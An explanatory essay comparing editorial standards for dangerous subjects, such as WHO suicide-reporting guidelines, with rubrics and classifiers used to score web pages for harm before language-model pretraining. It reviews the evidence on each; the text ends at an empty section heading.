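# Editorial standards for dangerous subjects as models for scoring AI training text

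## How training text is scored, and what framing means

An editorial standard is a written rule, adopted by a publisher or professional body, about what to include, what to leave out and which words to use when covering a subject. Newsrooms, health bodies, drug-information services and Wikipedia all have such rules for dangerous subjects such as suicide, terrorism, drugs and weapons. More recently, companies that build language models have begun writing rules for the same subjects so that they can grade web pages, partly for harm, before training a model on them. Many of these schemes confuse a page about a danger with a page that promotes it. Editors have dealt with that distinction for much longer, so their rules are an obvious place to look for better criteria.

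### From a rubric to a corpus

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Pretraining, the first phase of building one, uses by far the most text. The developer runs the program on a very large body of writing, the pretraining corpus, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Most of the corpus is web pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion tokens for the first open model from the AI company Reflection. No editorial staff could read that much, so developers use software to select the text.

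*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of choosing training text in unusual detail. The researchers were looking for educational pages rather than safe ones, but schemes that look for harm use the same method. It starts with a rubric, the written criteria for a score. The FineWeb rubric ran from 0 to 5 and was additive, with each criterion adding to the score, and this worked better than the other formats the researchers tried. One line in a rubric can shift what a corpus contains. For example, the researchers told the labelling model to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

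Next, Llama 3, a strong language model with 70 billion parameters, used the rubric to score 460,000 randomly chosen pages. The team trained a classifier, a much smaller model, to reproduce 410,000 of those scores and kept the other 50,000 for testing. The classifier then scored the whole collection of 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 hours of processor time. Pages that scored 3 or more went into a new corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, FineWeb-Edu.

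The small classifier is used to save money. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, which is already a filtered dataset, with a language model would cost about $46 million at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash model. To build its own corpus, restricted to elementary-school material, the project first ran a very fast classifier, then ran one 50 times as expensive on the roughly 266 million documents that remained.

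The developer gives up direct use of the rubric, because the small model learns to imitate the labels, including their errors. Scores meant to measure educational value have also reflected style and subject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. Three educational classifiers all gave the rewritten pages higher average scores. For roughly 5 to 7 per cent of pages, depending on the classifier, the new wording turned a rejection into an acceptance. People who applied the educational rubric to 100 pages scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the labelling model did, so part of the problem was in the labels. Rewording had changed the scores of those 100 pages a great deal, and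 the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Penedo and colleagues had already noticed that their classifier favoured pages on education and history and reduced the share of pages on business, entertainment and travel.

Once every document has a score, the simplest option is to remove those on the wrong side of a threshold. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes removal and its alternatives with one formula, which gives each of *n* documents a probability *q* of appearing in training, where the probabilities add to 1. Removal is the special case in which each of the *k* remaining documents gets 1/*k* and the rest get zero. Reweighting allows any values, so a doubtful page can appear less often and a good one can appear several times, which is called upsampling. In the tests that *Olmo 3* (2025) reports, repeating the better pages more often beat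 a flat cut-off at every rate of repetition tried. Those tests concerned general quality, and it is unclear whether the result carries over to scores for harm.

A developer can also keep a harmful page and add to it, or rewrite it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did both. They scattered a special warning marker through passages their classifier had flagged, and they had a small language model rewrite harmful pages to keep the facts and explain the danger. This rewriting, which they call recontextualisation, produced more than 100 billion tokens. A newer variant leaves the original text unchanged and inserts a short comment on its content. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes this, as does *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), whose comments refer to a written list of values.

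### Subject, framing and actionable detail

To score harm, Maini and colleagues grade pages from 0 to 5, while *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into Safe, Topical and Toxic. Any harm rubric has to account for three properties of a document. Its subject is what the text is about. Its framing is how the text treats the subject, including the writer's stance and tone and the causes, consequences and context the writer gives. Its actionable detail is the information that would help a reader carry out a harmful act.

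These come apart more easily than one might expect. Here are two invented passages about bicycle theft at an invented station.

> Nobody in town lifts a bike like the Canal Street crew. They are quick and fearless, and the commuters who walk home can afford another bike.

> Bicycle theft at Canal Street station is a mean little crime, and one night nurse has already lost her job because of it. The thieves steal from the racks behind the ticket hall between six and seven in the evening, after the attendant leaves, because the only camera points at the front door.

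Both passages are about bicycle theft. The first admires the thieves and dismisses the loss, but it contains nothing that would help someone steal a bicycle. The second condemns the thieves and shows how the theft affected a person, but its last sentence gives a place, an hour and a blind spot. Moving that sentence to the end of the first passage would make the admiring text useful to a thief, while the second would still condemn the theft but no longer help anyone commit one. All four combinations of framing and detail are therefore possible without changing the subject.

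If a rubric uses a single harm score, it needs a rule for pages where the two properties point to different scores, as they do in the second passage. Without one, the labelling model will settle each case page by page, perhaps inconsistently. The rule can't simply count detail as harm, because the station's manager needs that last sentence to move the camera.

Tone also deserves some suspicion, because a page can recommend something dreadful in a calm, encyclopaedic voice, and a survivor's account of the same thing may be furious and full of swearing. Tone is the easiest part of framing to detect, and the Wikipedia experiment shows how much a change of presentation alone can shift a classifier's score.

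### Word lists and the C4 corpus

Before classifiers became common, developers often screened pages with a blocklist, a list of words whose presence disqualifies a page. The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They removed any page that contained a word on a public list of obscenities, which was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. They also removed every page with a curly bracket, to exclude computer code.

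In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what the list had removed. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others contained pages on science, medicine and health, or on law and politics. Using a model that predicts dialect from word use, they also estimated that the list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. They recommended against using blocklists to build a corpus from the web.

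A false positive is a harmless page that a scheme marks as harmful, and C4's list produced many. It also let harmful pages through. When Mendu and colleagues ran their labelling prompt over a million C4 pages, it labelled about 2.1 per cent as toxic, compared with 4.1 per cent of a sample from Common Crawl, the raw web archive behind C4. C4 had also been through several other filters, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the list.

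Adding more words to the blocklist would not have fixed this. A blocklist tests whether a given string appears, which depends mostly on the subject and the writer's vocabulary. Framing depends on how the sentences fit together, including who is speaking, whether the writer agrees with the speaker, and what happens to people afterwards. Of the two passages above, a blocklist containing "theft" would remove the one that condemns bicycle theft and keep the one that celebrates it, because the admirer wrote "lifts". Xu and colleagues note that hand-written rules are transparent and need little computation, and most open corpora still use some of them, but such rules detect only surface features of a document.

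### How to tell whether a scorer works

Suppose the task is to flag harmful documents. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the scorer flags. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either is low.

High precision is hard to achieve when the target is rare. If 1,000 of a million pages are harmful, a classifier that flags 90 per cent of the harmful pages and only 1 per cent of the harmless ones will flag 900 harmful pages and 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 8 per cent and its F1 about 0.15.

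Minder and colleagues ran the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* over roughly 500 million documents. They then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore 975 pages that the classifier had given the top score for harm. The stronger model rated 2.7 per cent of them as severe and 61 per cent as benign. Typical false positives included spam, source code, domain-registration records and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle dangerous chemicals safely. The second scores came from a language model rather than people, so they call for some caution, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. The audit gives no figure for recall over the whole corpus, because it sampled only pages that the classifier had already flagged.

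The harm from a false positive depends on what the developer does with flagged pages. In Minder and colleagues' main method, a harmless page received an unnecessary comment. A scheme that deletes flagged pages would remove a harmless page, such as a safety data sheet, from the training text.

Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues followed nearly the same policy, though they describe it in opposite terms. Both accepted losing good text in order to keep bad text out. Li and colleagues say they chose precision over recall, because they were counting the pages they wanted to keep. On a test set of graded readings, their filter let through none of the material above elementary level and threw away about 65 per cent of the suitable passages. Maini and colleagues say they aimed for recall, because they were counting the pages they wanted to catch, and they took the higher of two classifiers'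 scores so that either one could flag a page. With dangerous subjects, much of the good text that this policy risks losing is text about danger.

All of these figures are calculated against a set of answers treated as correct, which may come from a model or from people. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has an F1 of 82 per cent measured against Llama 3's labels, so it imitates Llama 3 fairly well, but this doesn't show whether Llama 3 was right. When people supply the answers, researchers usually report how far they agreed. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the documents rather than from differences between raters or noise. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two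 specialists who labelled 491 web pages for Mendu and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.77. Neither measure detects mistakes that all the raters share.

### Rules written for people

An editor who applies a standard on suicide or terrorism has a reader in mind, perhaps one in distress, and wants to avoid making things worse for that person. The editor can also send the draft back. A scoring pipeline mostly handles text that was published long ago and will be used to train a model. Each page changes the model's parameters very slightly, along with billions of other pages, and the model later writes for people who will never see that page.

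A page that is good for a reader is not necessarily good for a model. Xu and colleagues define a high-quality example as one that improves the training run's objective given the model's current state, so quality depends on the model as well as the text. A rule requiring reporters to leave out a detail may well protect a reader who would not have gone looking for it. But a model trained on the whole web can learn that detail from another page, and whether the careful article still helps the model depends on what models learn from framing.

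The editorial standards were written to protect human readers, while a rubric shapes what a model learns. Which of the rules still make sense for that new purpose, and which of those could a classifier apply without an editor's judgement?

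## Two existing scoring schemes for harmful web text

Maini et al. and Mendu et al. both published their criteria for grading web pages for harm, so readers can check how the criteria treat a page about a danger. Maini et al.'s scale raises the page's score because of its subject alone. Mendu et al. have a separate class for such pages, but their models have trouble identifying which pages belong in it.

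### The 0-to-5 safety prompt

Maini and colleagues ask a language model whether a text suits public use, classrooms or a general audience. Their prompt has six levels, each with several lines on language, themes, advice and the like. Here is a selection.

| Score | Label | Some of what earns it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Safe | No profanity, violence, adult themes or references to illegal activity |
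| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity; references to alcohol; casual mentions of stressful topics |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults; mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer; brief mentions of political or religious beliefs |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Prejudiced remarks; non-graphic sexual content; brief, undetailed mentions of weaponry, self-harm or crimes |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs; extremist beliefs; detailed references to illegal activities; encouraging self-harm or violence |
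| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech; threats; promoting or teaching illegal or harmful acts; exposing private information |

The FineWeb rubric adds up points, but with this one the model assigns the highest score that applies, so a single criterion can determine the score of a whole page. For dangerous subjects, the most important criterion is at level 3, which a brief mention of weaponry, self-harm or crime is enough to meet, even if the text describes nothing in detail. A leaflet telling parents where to find help for a child who self-harms would score at least 3, as would a local newspaper's paragraph about a burglary. Neither page promotes or teaches anything harmful, yet the rubric places both at the same level as prejudiced remarks about a social group.

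A more thorough page can score higher. If the newspaper follows the burglary through to trial and prints a full account, that may count as a detailed reference to illegal activities, which earns a 4, the same as encouraging self-harm. The prompt includes an instruction to consider context and tone, and its lines about encouragement and promotion concern framing. But for weapons, self-harm and crime, framing can only raise the score. No line lowers it because the writer condemns the act, shows what it did to people or says where to get help. Without the sentence about the camera, the two invented passages about bicycle theft both score 3 on a literal reading, even though one condemns the theft and the other admires the thieves.

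The idea behind the rubric is sensible. It works much like a film rating, and a parent choosing what a seven-year-old may read wants to know if a text mentions self-harm, even if it does so responsibly. But Maini and colleagues themselves compare pretraining to a child's education, in which hard topics come with supervision, and a school would hand out material like the leaflet.

The researchers also used the score to decide what to do with each page. They recontextualised pages scoring 1 to 3 and turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into invented dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses. The full account of the burglary, with a score of 4, would become one of these dialogues and would probably lose most of its facts.

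One of their published examples of rewriting starts from an online image gallery page that shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a parent explains to a child what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. The framing is very different, but the new text still mentions a crime, so the rubric, read literally, also gives it a 3 or more. The scale therefore doesn't measure the improvement that the rewriting was supposed to make.

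In the same work, Maini and colleagues propose a report card for training sets, which has a similar weakness. It counts how often certain phrases occur per million tokens. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", and the list for elections includes "voter suppression". Pages that offer help or investigate wrongdoing also use these phrases, probably more often than harmful pages do, so a reader can't tell from a count which kind of page produced it. The researchers do note that the counts should not fall to zero after rewriting, since the rewritten text still discusses the subject.

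### From the prompt to a final score

Maini and colleagues used the prompt to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of FineWeb pages, and they treated its scores as correct. Two cheaper models then scored pages at scale. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model given the same prompt. The other was gte-base, a much smaller model that turns a passage into a list of numbers. The researchers trained gte-base on labelled examples to predict the score, penalizing mistakes on pages scoring above 0 more heavily than mistakes on harmless ones. The final score is the higher of the two models' scores.

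Longer test pages involve another maximum. Because gte-base reads 512 tokens at a time, the researchers cut these pages into chunks and kept the highest chunk score. A long page can therefore get the score of the worst line in its worst chunk, according to whichever model is stricter. Chunking is a particular problem when the meaning of a passage depends on its framing. If an article quotes an extremist at length and then rebuts the argument, the quotation may fill a chunk by itself and be scored without the rebuttal.

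The pair caught 95 per cent of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, and 75 per cent of those it had scored 3 or more. The pair did less well at matching exact scores, with an F1 of 0.36 averaged over the six levels, compared with 0.41 for gte-base alone. The pair tended to over-score pages whose reference score was 0.

Existing tools had far lower recall. At the threshold of 3, Llama Guard, a Meta model for checking chatbot conversations, caught 26 per cent and a profanity checker caught 9 per cent. Some of that gap probably comes from differing definitions, because Meta did not design Llama Guard to flag passing mentions of a crime.

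### Misreadings and faithful readings

Before choosing their final pair of models, Maini and colleagues tried several others, some of which gave odd scores. Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to a cheerful post about a student who had built robotic sunglasses, with a suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure as the stated reasons. The post opens with a joke that calls the sun a massive glowing ball sending out radiation. A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to an article on rainfall forecasts for a Canadian valley, citing financial advice and harmful activity. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing illegal activity.

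The Llama models often assigned a 4 or 5 where both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers gave a 0. The answer format may have contributed. About a quarter of the Llama answers did not follow the required structure, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer themselves, which left the model no room to reason first. The prompt's format also puts the score before the reason.

None of these three models is in the final pair, and a stronger model would not make such mistakes. It would still give the parents' leaflet a 3, though, because that is the correct score under the rubric. When a harmless page gets a high score, a developer therefore has to find out whether the model misapplied the rubric, which a better model would fix, or the rubric itself calls for that score, which only a better rubric would fix.

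Audits of the finished classifier do not separate them. When Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore flagged pages, it lowered 85 per cent of the 3s and 98 per cent of the 4s. Of 1,000 flagged pages with a 3 or 4, it raised only three to the severe level. Maini and colleagues replace a page with a refusal at level 4, where 98 per cent of the scores were lowered. The rubric is still in use. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces unsafe behaviour back to training documents, uses it as a baseline, with Qwen 3 8B scoring every document.

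### Safe, Topical and Toxic

Mendu and colleagues object that sorting pages only into safe and toxic can get a medical article on suicide prevention labelled toxic because of its vocabulary. Their scheme grades each page on five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as conspiracy theories and health disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is Safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, Topical if it reports, studies or criticises it, and Toxic if it promotes or teaches it. Their examples include an IBM page explaining ethical hacking, which is Topical, and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web, which is Toxic.

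The leaflet for parents is clearly Topical under this scheme, whatever words it uses. This improves on a scale where the subject alone earns a 3. However, the scheme still mixes two of the three properties of a document, framing and actionable detail, because Toxic covers both pages that romanticise suicide and pages that give instructions. The passage that condemns bicycle theft but reveals the camera's blind spot fits both Topical and Toxic. Topical also includes both neutral records of extremist activity and campaigns against hatred, so a developer who wanted to upsample the campaigns could not pick them out.

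To test the scheme, Mendu and colleagues took a million random pages from Common Crawl and had GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, pick out any even remotely connected to the five harms. It picked out about 50,000. They drew a sample from these, balanced by topic, and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of harmful content, labelled the pages. GPT-4o then labelled the same pages using a detailed prompt. The results below are for the Toxic class.

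| Kind of harm | Topical pages in test | Toxic pages in test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate and violence | 59 | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ideological | 45 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sexual | 40 | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 29 | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted | 38 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Toxic for any harm | | | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

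The overall F1 of 0.83 is higher than the F1 for every category except sexual content, probably because a page the model calls toxic under the wrong category still counts as correct once the categories are pooled. The researchers also revised the prompt repeatedly to improve results on this evaluation set, so 0.83 may be somewhat inflated.

The self-harm figures are based on only 12 toxic pages. The model found 10 of them (a recall of 0.83) and wrongly flagged about 7 other pages (a precision of 0.59). The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for recall is about 0.55 to 0.95, so the sample is too small to justify choosing one rubric over another for suicide content.

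### Pages that report harm

Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak scores for hate and violence to what they call the reporting page, which reports a harmful act or statement without justifying or promoting it. A typical case is a news story about a politician insulting a minority, which is harmless even though it repeats the insult word for word.

Linguists and philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that language models often failed to make this distinction. When detecting hate speech and misinformation, the models they tested therefore flagged people who had quoted a harmful statement to refute it. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors. Mendu and colleagues' prompt already included similar guidance on discussing versus promoting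 harm, along with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but pages that reported on harmful subjects still caused trouble.

Mistaking reports for toxic pages would lower precision, but it doesn't explain the recall of 0.61, which means the model missed about four in ten of the pages that the specialists considered hateful or violent. Some of those pages may have looked like reports. A site can express hostility toward an ethnic group through its choice of stories, by passing on one neutrally worded crime report after another about that group. If some did look like reports, a rule that excuses every report would improve precision but lower recall further.

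Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels on about 253,000 pages to train a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, which repeats the error. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and reads up to 1,024 tokens. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, its F1 on the Toxic class is 0.85. It scores 0.88 on self-inflicted harm, although GPT-4o's labels in that category scored only 0.69 against human labels. On hate and violence it scores 0.51 and finds 44 per cent of the toxic pages. Most of its false positives were again reporting pages, and the researchers attribute part of the problem to confusion in its training labels.

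Doubling the limit on how much of the page was read, from 512 to 1,024 tokens, raised the overall F1 slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. This fits the idea that framing often depends on text some distance from the offending sentence.

The same prompt gave very different results when other models ran it. On the 491 pages, Gemini 2 Flash reached an F1 of 0.64, Gemma 2 27B reached 0.35, and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek's R1 reached 0.06. Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer, reached 0.63. Recall fell most, with the R1 model finding only 3 per cent of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues had expected a drop because they tuned the prompt to GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and current ones may well follow the prompt better. Still, the results depend on the model as well as the rubric, so anyone who borrows a published rubric has to test it again with the model that will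 apply it.

### How common each class is

Mendu and colleagues also ran the prompt over a million pages from each of three corpora.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic for any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical for any harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Hate and violence: Toxic | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Hate and violence: Topical | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
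| Self-inflicted harm: Toxic | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-inflicted harm: Topical | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The remaining pages, roughly 85 to 93 per cent depending on the corpus, are Safe. Toxic pages slightly outnumber topical ones in the raw archive, but topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one in the two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. Their filters remove many shopping sites and leave a larger share of news, health and law, where people write seriously about dangerous things. Filtering by subject would therefore discard up to 14 per cent of FineWeb to remove the 4 per cent that is toxic.

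Any errors in the prompt's labels carry over into these shares. For hate and violence, FineWeb has more than ten topical pages for each toxic one. If the model mislabelled just 4 per cent of the topical pages as toxic, those pages would make up nearly half of the 0.3 per cent it flagged. Self-inflicted harm is FineWeb's largest toxic category, at 1.6 per cent, but the test had only 12 toxic pages in that category. The broad finding that good web corpora contain much more discussion of harm than promotion of it is probably right, but I would not rely on the individual percentages.

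### Framing in newer schemes

*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with 18 separate properties, including educational value, commercial bias and intended audience.

Small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, fill in all 18 fields at once. Idahl and colleagues have released annotations for more than three billion documents. One run covered about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on 3,936 processors, so the computing required is no longer a strong reason to ask only one question about each page.

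Its safety field treats dangerous subjects more leniently than the 0-to-5 prompt does. A brief, appropriate mention of a sensitive topic counts only as a mild concern, the second-lowest of five levels. Under the model's guidelines, intent also matters, and discussing a harmful topic for education differs from promoting it. But the model still records its answer in a single field, where dangerous how-to guides and promotion of self-harm are both rated "harmful". Someone using the annotations can't select pages that discuss suicide and discourage it.

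The evidence on accuracy is also limited. Idahl and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents and found an overall agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but they did not check the labels against human ones. They also have not tested whether selecting training text with these fields produces a better model.

Another approach, used in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), considers the harm of removing text as well as the harm of keeping it. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and said what harm each choice might cause. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences flagged by four older pretraining filters (two word lists and two classifiers). This figure is not an error rate for the web, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems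 disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

They wanted to keep 76 sentences because they held practical information, such as how clinicians examine a wart, and 16 because they were first-person testimony. They marked 35 for removal as soft invitations to risky behaviour. One of these was an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which all four filters had passed. It contains no slur or obscenity but is objectionable because it tries to sell the reader a drug.

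Two schemes from outside pretraining do record framing separately from topic. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), which concerns harmful chat conversations, has a model record the topic and then whether the speaker endorses it, rejects it, reports it, treats it as hypothetical or leaves the matter unclear. The model must quote the exact words that support its answer, abstain when there is too little context, and not judge severity at this stage. A web page that reports on a harmful subject would clearly fit the "reports" label. However, the project kept the stance labels only as background data and did not train its detector on them.

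*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of the Chinese social network Weibo, codes a comment's stance separately from its toxicity. A comment is toxic only if the commenter personally uses an insult, threat or similar expression, and a report of somebody else's abuse is explicitly non-toxic. Under that rule, the politician's insult would not make the news story toxic, because the journalist is only reporting it. The rule would need some adapting for web pages, which often have several speakers and reveal the writer's own view only through what the page includes.

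## Suicide-reporting guidelines and the evidence behind them

Suicide is a harder case than a reported insult because deaths can rise even after an accurate report that doesn't endorse suicide. Researchers have studied this since the 1970s, and health bodies have used their findings to write detailed rules for newsrooms.

The World Health Organization (WHO) writes the main international guidelines with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. *Preventing suicide* (2023) is the fourth version of a guide for journalists first published in 2000. It has six dos and eight don'ts, but no general advice to avoid the subject. WHO calls the belief that talking about suicide encourages it a common myth, and recommends more coverage of people who survived a crisis.

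### What WHO asks of journalists

| Recommendation | Reason | Limits and exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say where to get help | The story may reach, or upset, people who need it | Name only a few services, because a long list is overwhelming |
| Teach the facts about suicide and prevention | Imitation is more likely after reports that repeat myths | Leave myths out where possible, even to correct them, because people tend to remember the myth |
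| Tell stories of people who coped | Readers may adopt the same ways of coping | Do not make the person a hero or the recovery a miracle |
| Take extra care with celebrities | Glorifying the death can suggest that society honours suicide | Cover the person's life and the effect of the loss instead |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people or those who have been suicidal | They may be in crisis, and grief distorts memory | Never interview a child who has lost a parent to suicide |
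| Look after the journalists | The work can distress them too | |
| Do not make it the top story or repeat it unduly | Prominence and repetition make imitation more likely | |
| Do not describe the method | A vulnerable reader may copy it, and new methods can spread | If editors decide to include it: once, in the middle of the story, in the most general terms |
| Do not name or describe the place | A place can gain a reputation that leads to more deaths there | |
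| Do not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | Such language misinforms readers and can add to stigma, which keeps people from seeking help | |
| Do not reduce the cause to one factor | It is inaccurate, and readers with the same problem may identify with the person who died | |
| Keep headlines plain, without the method, the place or the word "suicide" | Headlines exist to attract attention | An article on prevention may use the word |
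| Do not use photographs, footage, recordings or links | Vulnerable readers may recall the images in a later crisis | A picture of a person who was not well known needs the family's permission and a modest position |
| Do not report the details of a suicide note | It can romanticise the death and distress the family | None, even if the note is already public |

The rule on methods is the strictest about detail, but WHO leaves room for news judgement by asking journalists to avoid describing a method "whenever possible". An editor who decides that readers need to know the method can still limit the harm by keeping it out of the headline and opening paragraph and by leaving out quantities, brand names and how the person obtained the means.

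In the terms used for web pages, the rules on methods and places restrict actionable detail, and those on single causes, romantic language and sources of help concern framing. The rules on page position and repetition depend on how a newsroom presents a story, so you can't tell from an article's text whether the newsroom followed them. WHO also warns against flooding a community with stories about suicide, even helpful ones, and you can't detect that problem from a single article.

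### The Werther and Papageno effects

The Werther effect, a rise in suicides after certain kinds of suicide coverage, is named after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero takes his own life. Several countries banned the book after reports that readers had died by suicide dressed like him. The evidence remained anecdotal until the 1970s, when the sociologist David Phillips compared US suicide counts with newspaper front pages over 20 years. According to WHO's review of the research, 33 months in that period had a front-page story about a suicide, and suicides rose in 26 of them. If the stories had made no difference, a rise would be expected in about half of those months.

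The Papageno effect, the opposite of the copycat effect, is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories of people coping with a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to die until others remind him of the alternatives. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) introduced the term. The study coded the content of 497 media items and compared it with suicide figures. In areas where reports about mastering a crisis reached a large share of the population, suicides fell afterwards.

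*Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) connects this research to social learning theory, Albert Bandura's account of how people learn by observing others. On that account, the two effects work the same way, and the outcome depends on what the person in the story does.

Researchers have suggested three mechanisms for the Werther effect. Readers may identify with the person who died, especially if they admire that person or share their age, gender or problem. Repeated coverage may make suicide look like a normal way to deal with trouble. And a report can teach a method, or bring one to mind for someone who is already thinking about suicide. These mechanisms need different remedies. For example, removing the method from a story would stop it from teaching that method but would do little about identification.

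### After a celebrity's suicide

The best evidence that media coverage affects suicide numbers comes from reports of celebrity suicides. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that compared suicide numbers before and after media reports. In 14 studies, which typically counted deaths for four weeks, total suicides in the population rose by an average of 13 per cent after reports of a celebrity's suicide (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 18). In 11 studies of cases where the media had reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30 per cent (18 to 44).

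The total number of suicides rose, so the effect can't be explained only by people who would have died anyway switching to the method in the news. Copying of the method probably doesn't account for the whole increase either. A 30 per cent rise in one method adds 13 per cent to the total only if that method already accounts for about 43 per cent of all suicides, and most methods are much less common than that. This is only a rough check, because the two averages come from different sets of studies. The rise was also larger after the deaths of entertainers (17 per cent) than after those of other public figures (8 per cent), which fits the idea that identification with the person who died matters.

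WHO concludes that the deaths linked to coverage are additional, rather than deaths that would have happened soon afterwards anyway. It reasons that if coverage only brought deaths forward, a matching dip would follow.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Results varied greatly from one celebrity to another, and some studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, which would make the average too high. The estimate fell to 10 per cent when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues either added studies with a serious risk of bias or kept only one of three studies about the actor Robin Williams.

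It is also unclear how much of the rise better journalism could prevent. A popular entertainer's death may distress admirers even if newspapers report it carefully. None of the pooled studies rated the coverage against reporting guidelines, so the 13 per cent is an average over good and bad reporting. WHO's review describes it as the average increase after "sensationalist" reporting, but the studies can't show that.

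For general reporting on suicide, the meta-analysis found no clear association with suicide rates. The rate ratio for each additional article was 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008), where 1 means no change. This is limited reassurance, because an increase of 0.2 per cent per article would compound to about 10 per cent over 50 articles. The five studies mostly looked only at the following day. They also counted every article that mentioned suicide, so the effects of harmful and protective articles may have cancelled out.

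### Which features of a story matter

There is less evidence about which features of a story cause harm, which anyone scoring individual articles needs to know. WHO's review describes a US study of newspaper stories about suicides among young people, by Gould and colleagues. Stories about the first death in a cluster were more often on the front page or illustrated, more often had the word "suicide" or the method in the headline, and gave more detail. An Australian study by Pirkis and colleagues linked increases in suicides to repeated reports that described methods or reinforced public misconceptions.

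These features are hard to study separately because they tend to occur together. A front-page story is likely to have a photograph, a striking headline and several follow-ups, and editors put a death on the front page partly because it has already shocked the community. Studies of published news can therefore show that a certain style of coverage is followed by more deaths, but not which part of a story an editor should cut.

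The rule against describing methods has the strongest support because the effect appears in deaths by the reported method, as one would expect. But the 30 per cent figure does not show how many deaths leaving out the method would prevent, because the pooled studies did not compare celebrity suicides where the media reported the method with similar ones where they withheld it.

WHO prefers "died by suicide" to "committed suicide" because the older phrase implies a crime and adds to the stigma that bereaved people face. That is a good reason to change the phrase, but WHO cites no evidence that the change affects the number of suicides. A page that says "committed" but is otherwise careful probably does less harm than one that follows every wording rule but describes the method in detail.

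### Trials of recovery stories

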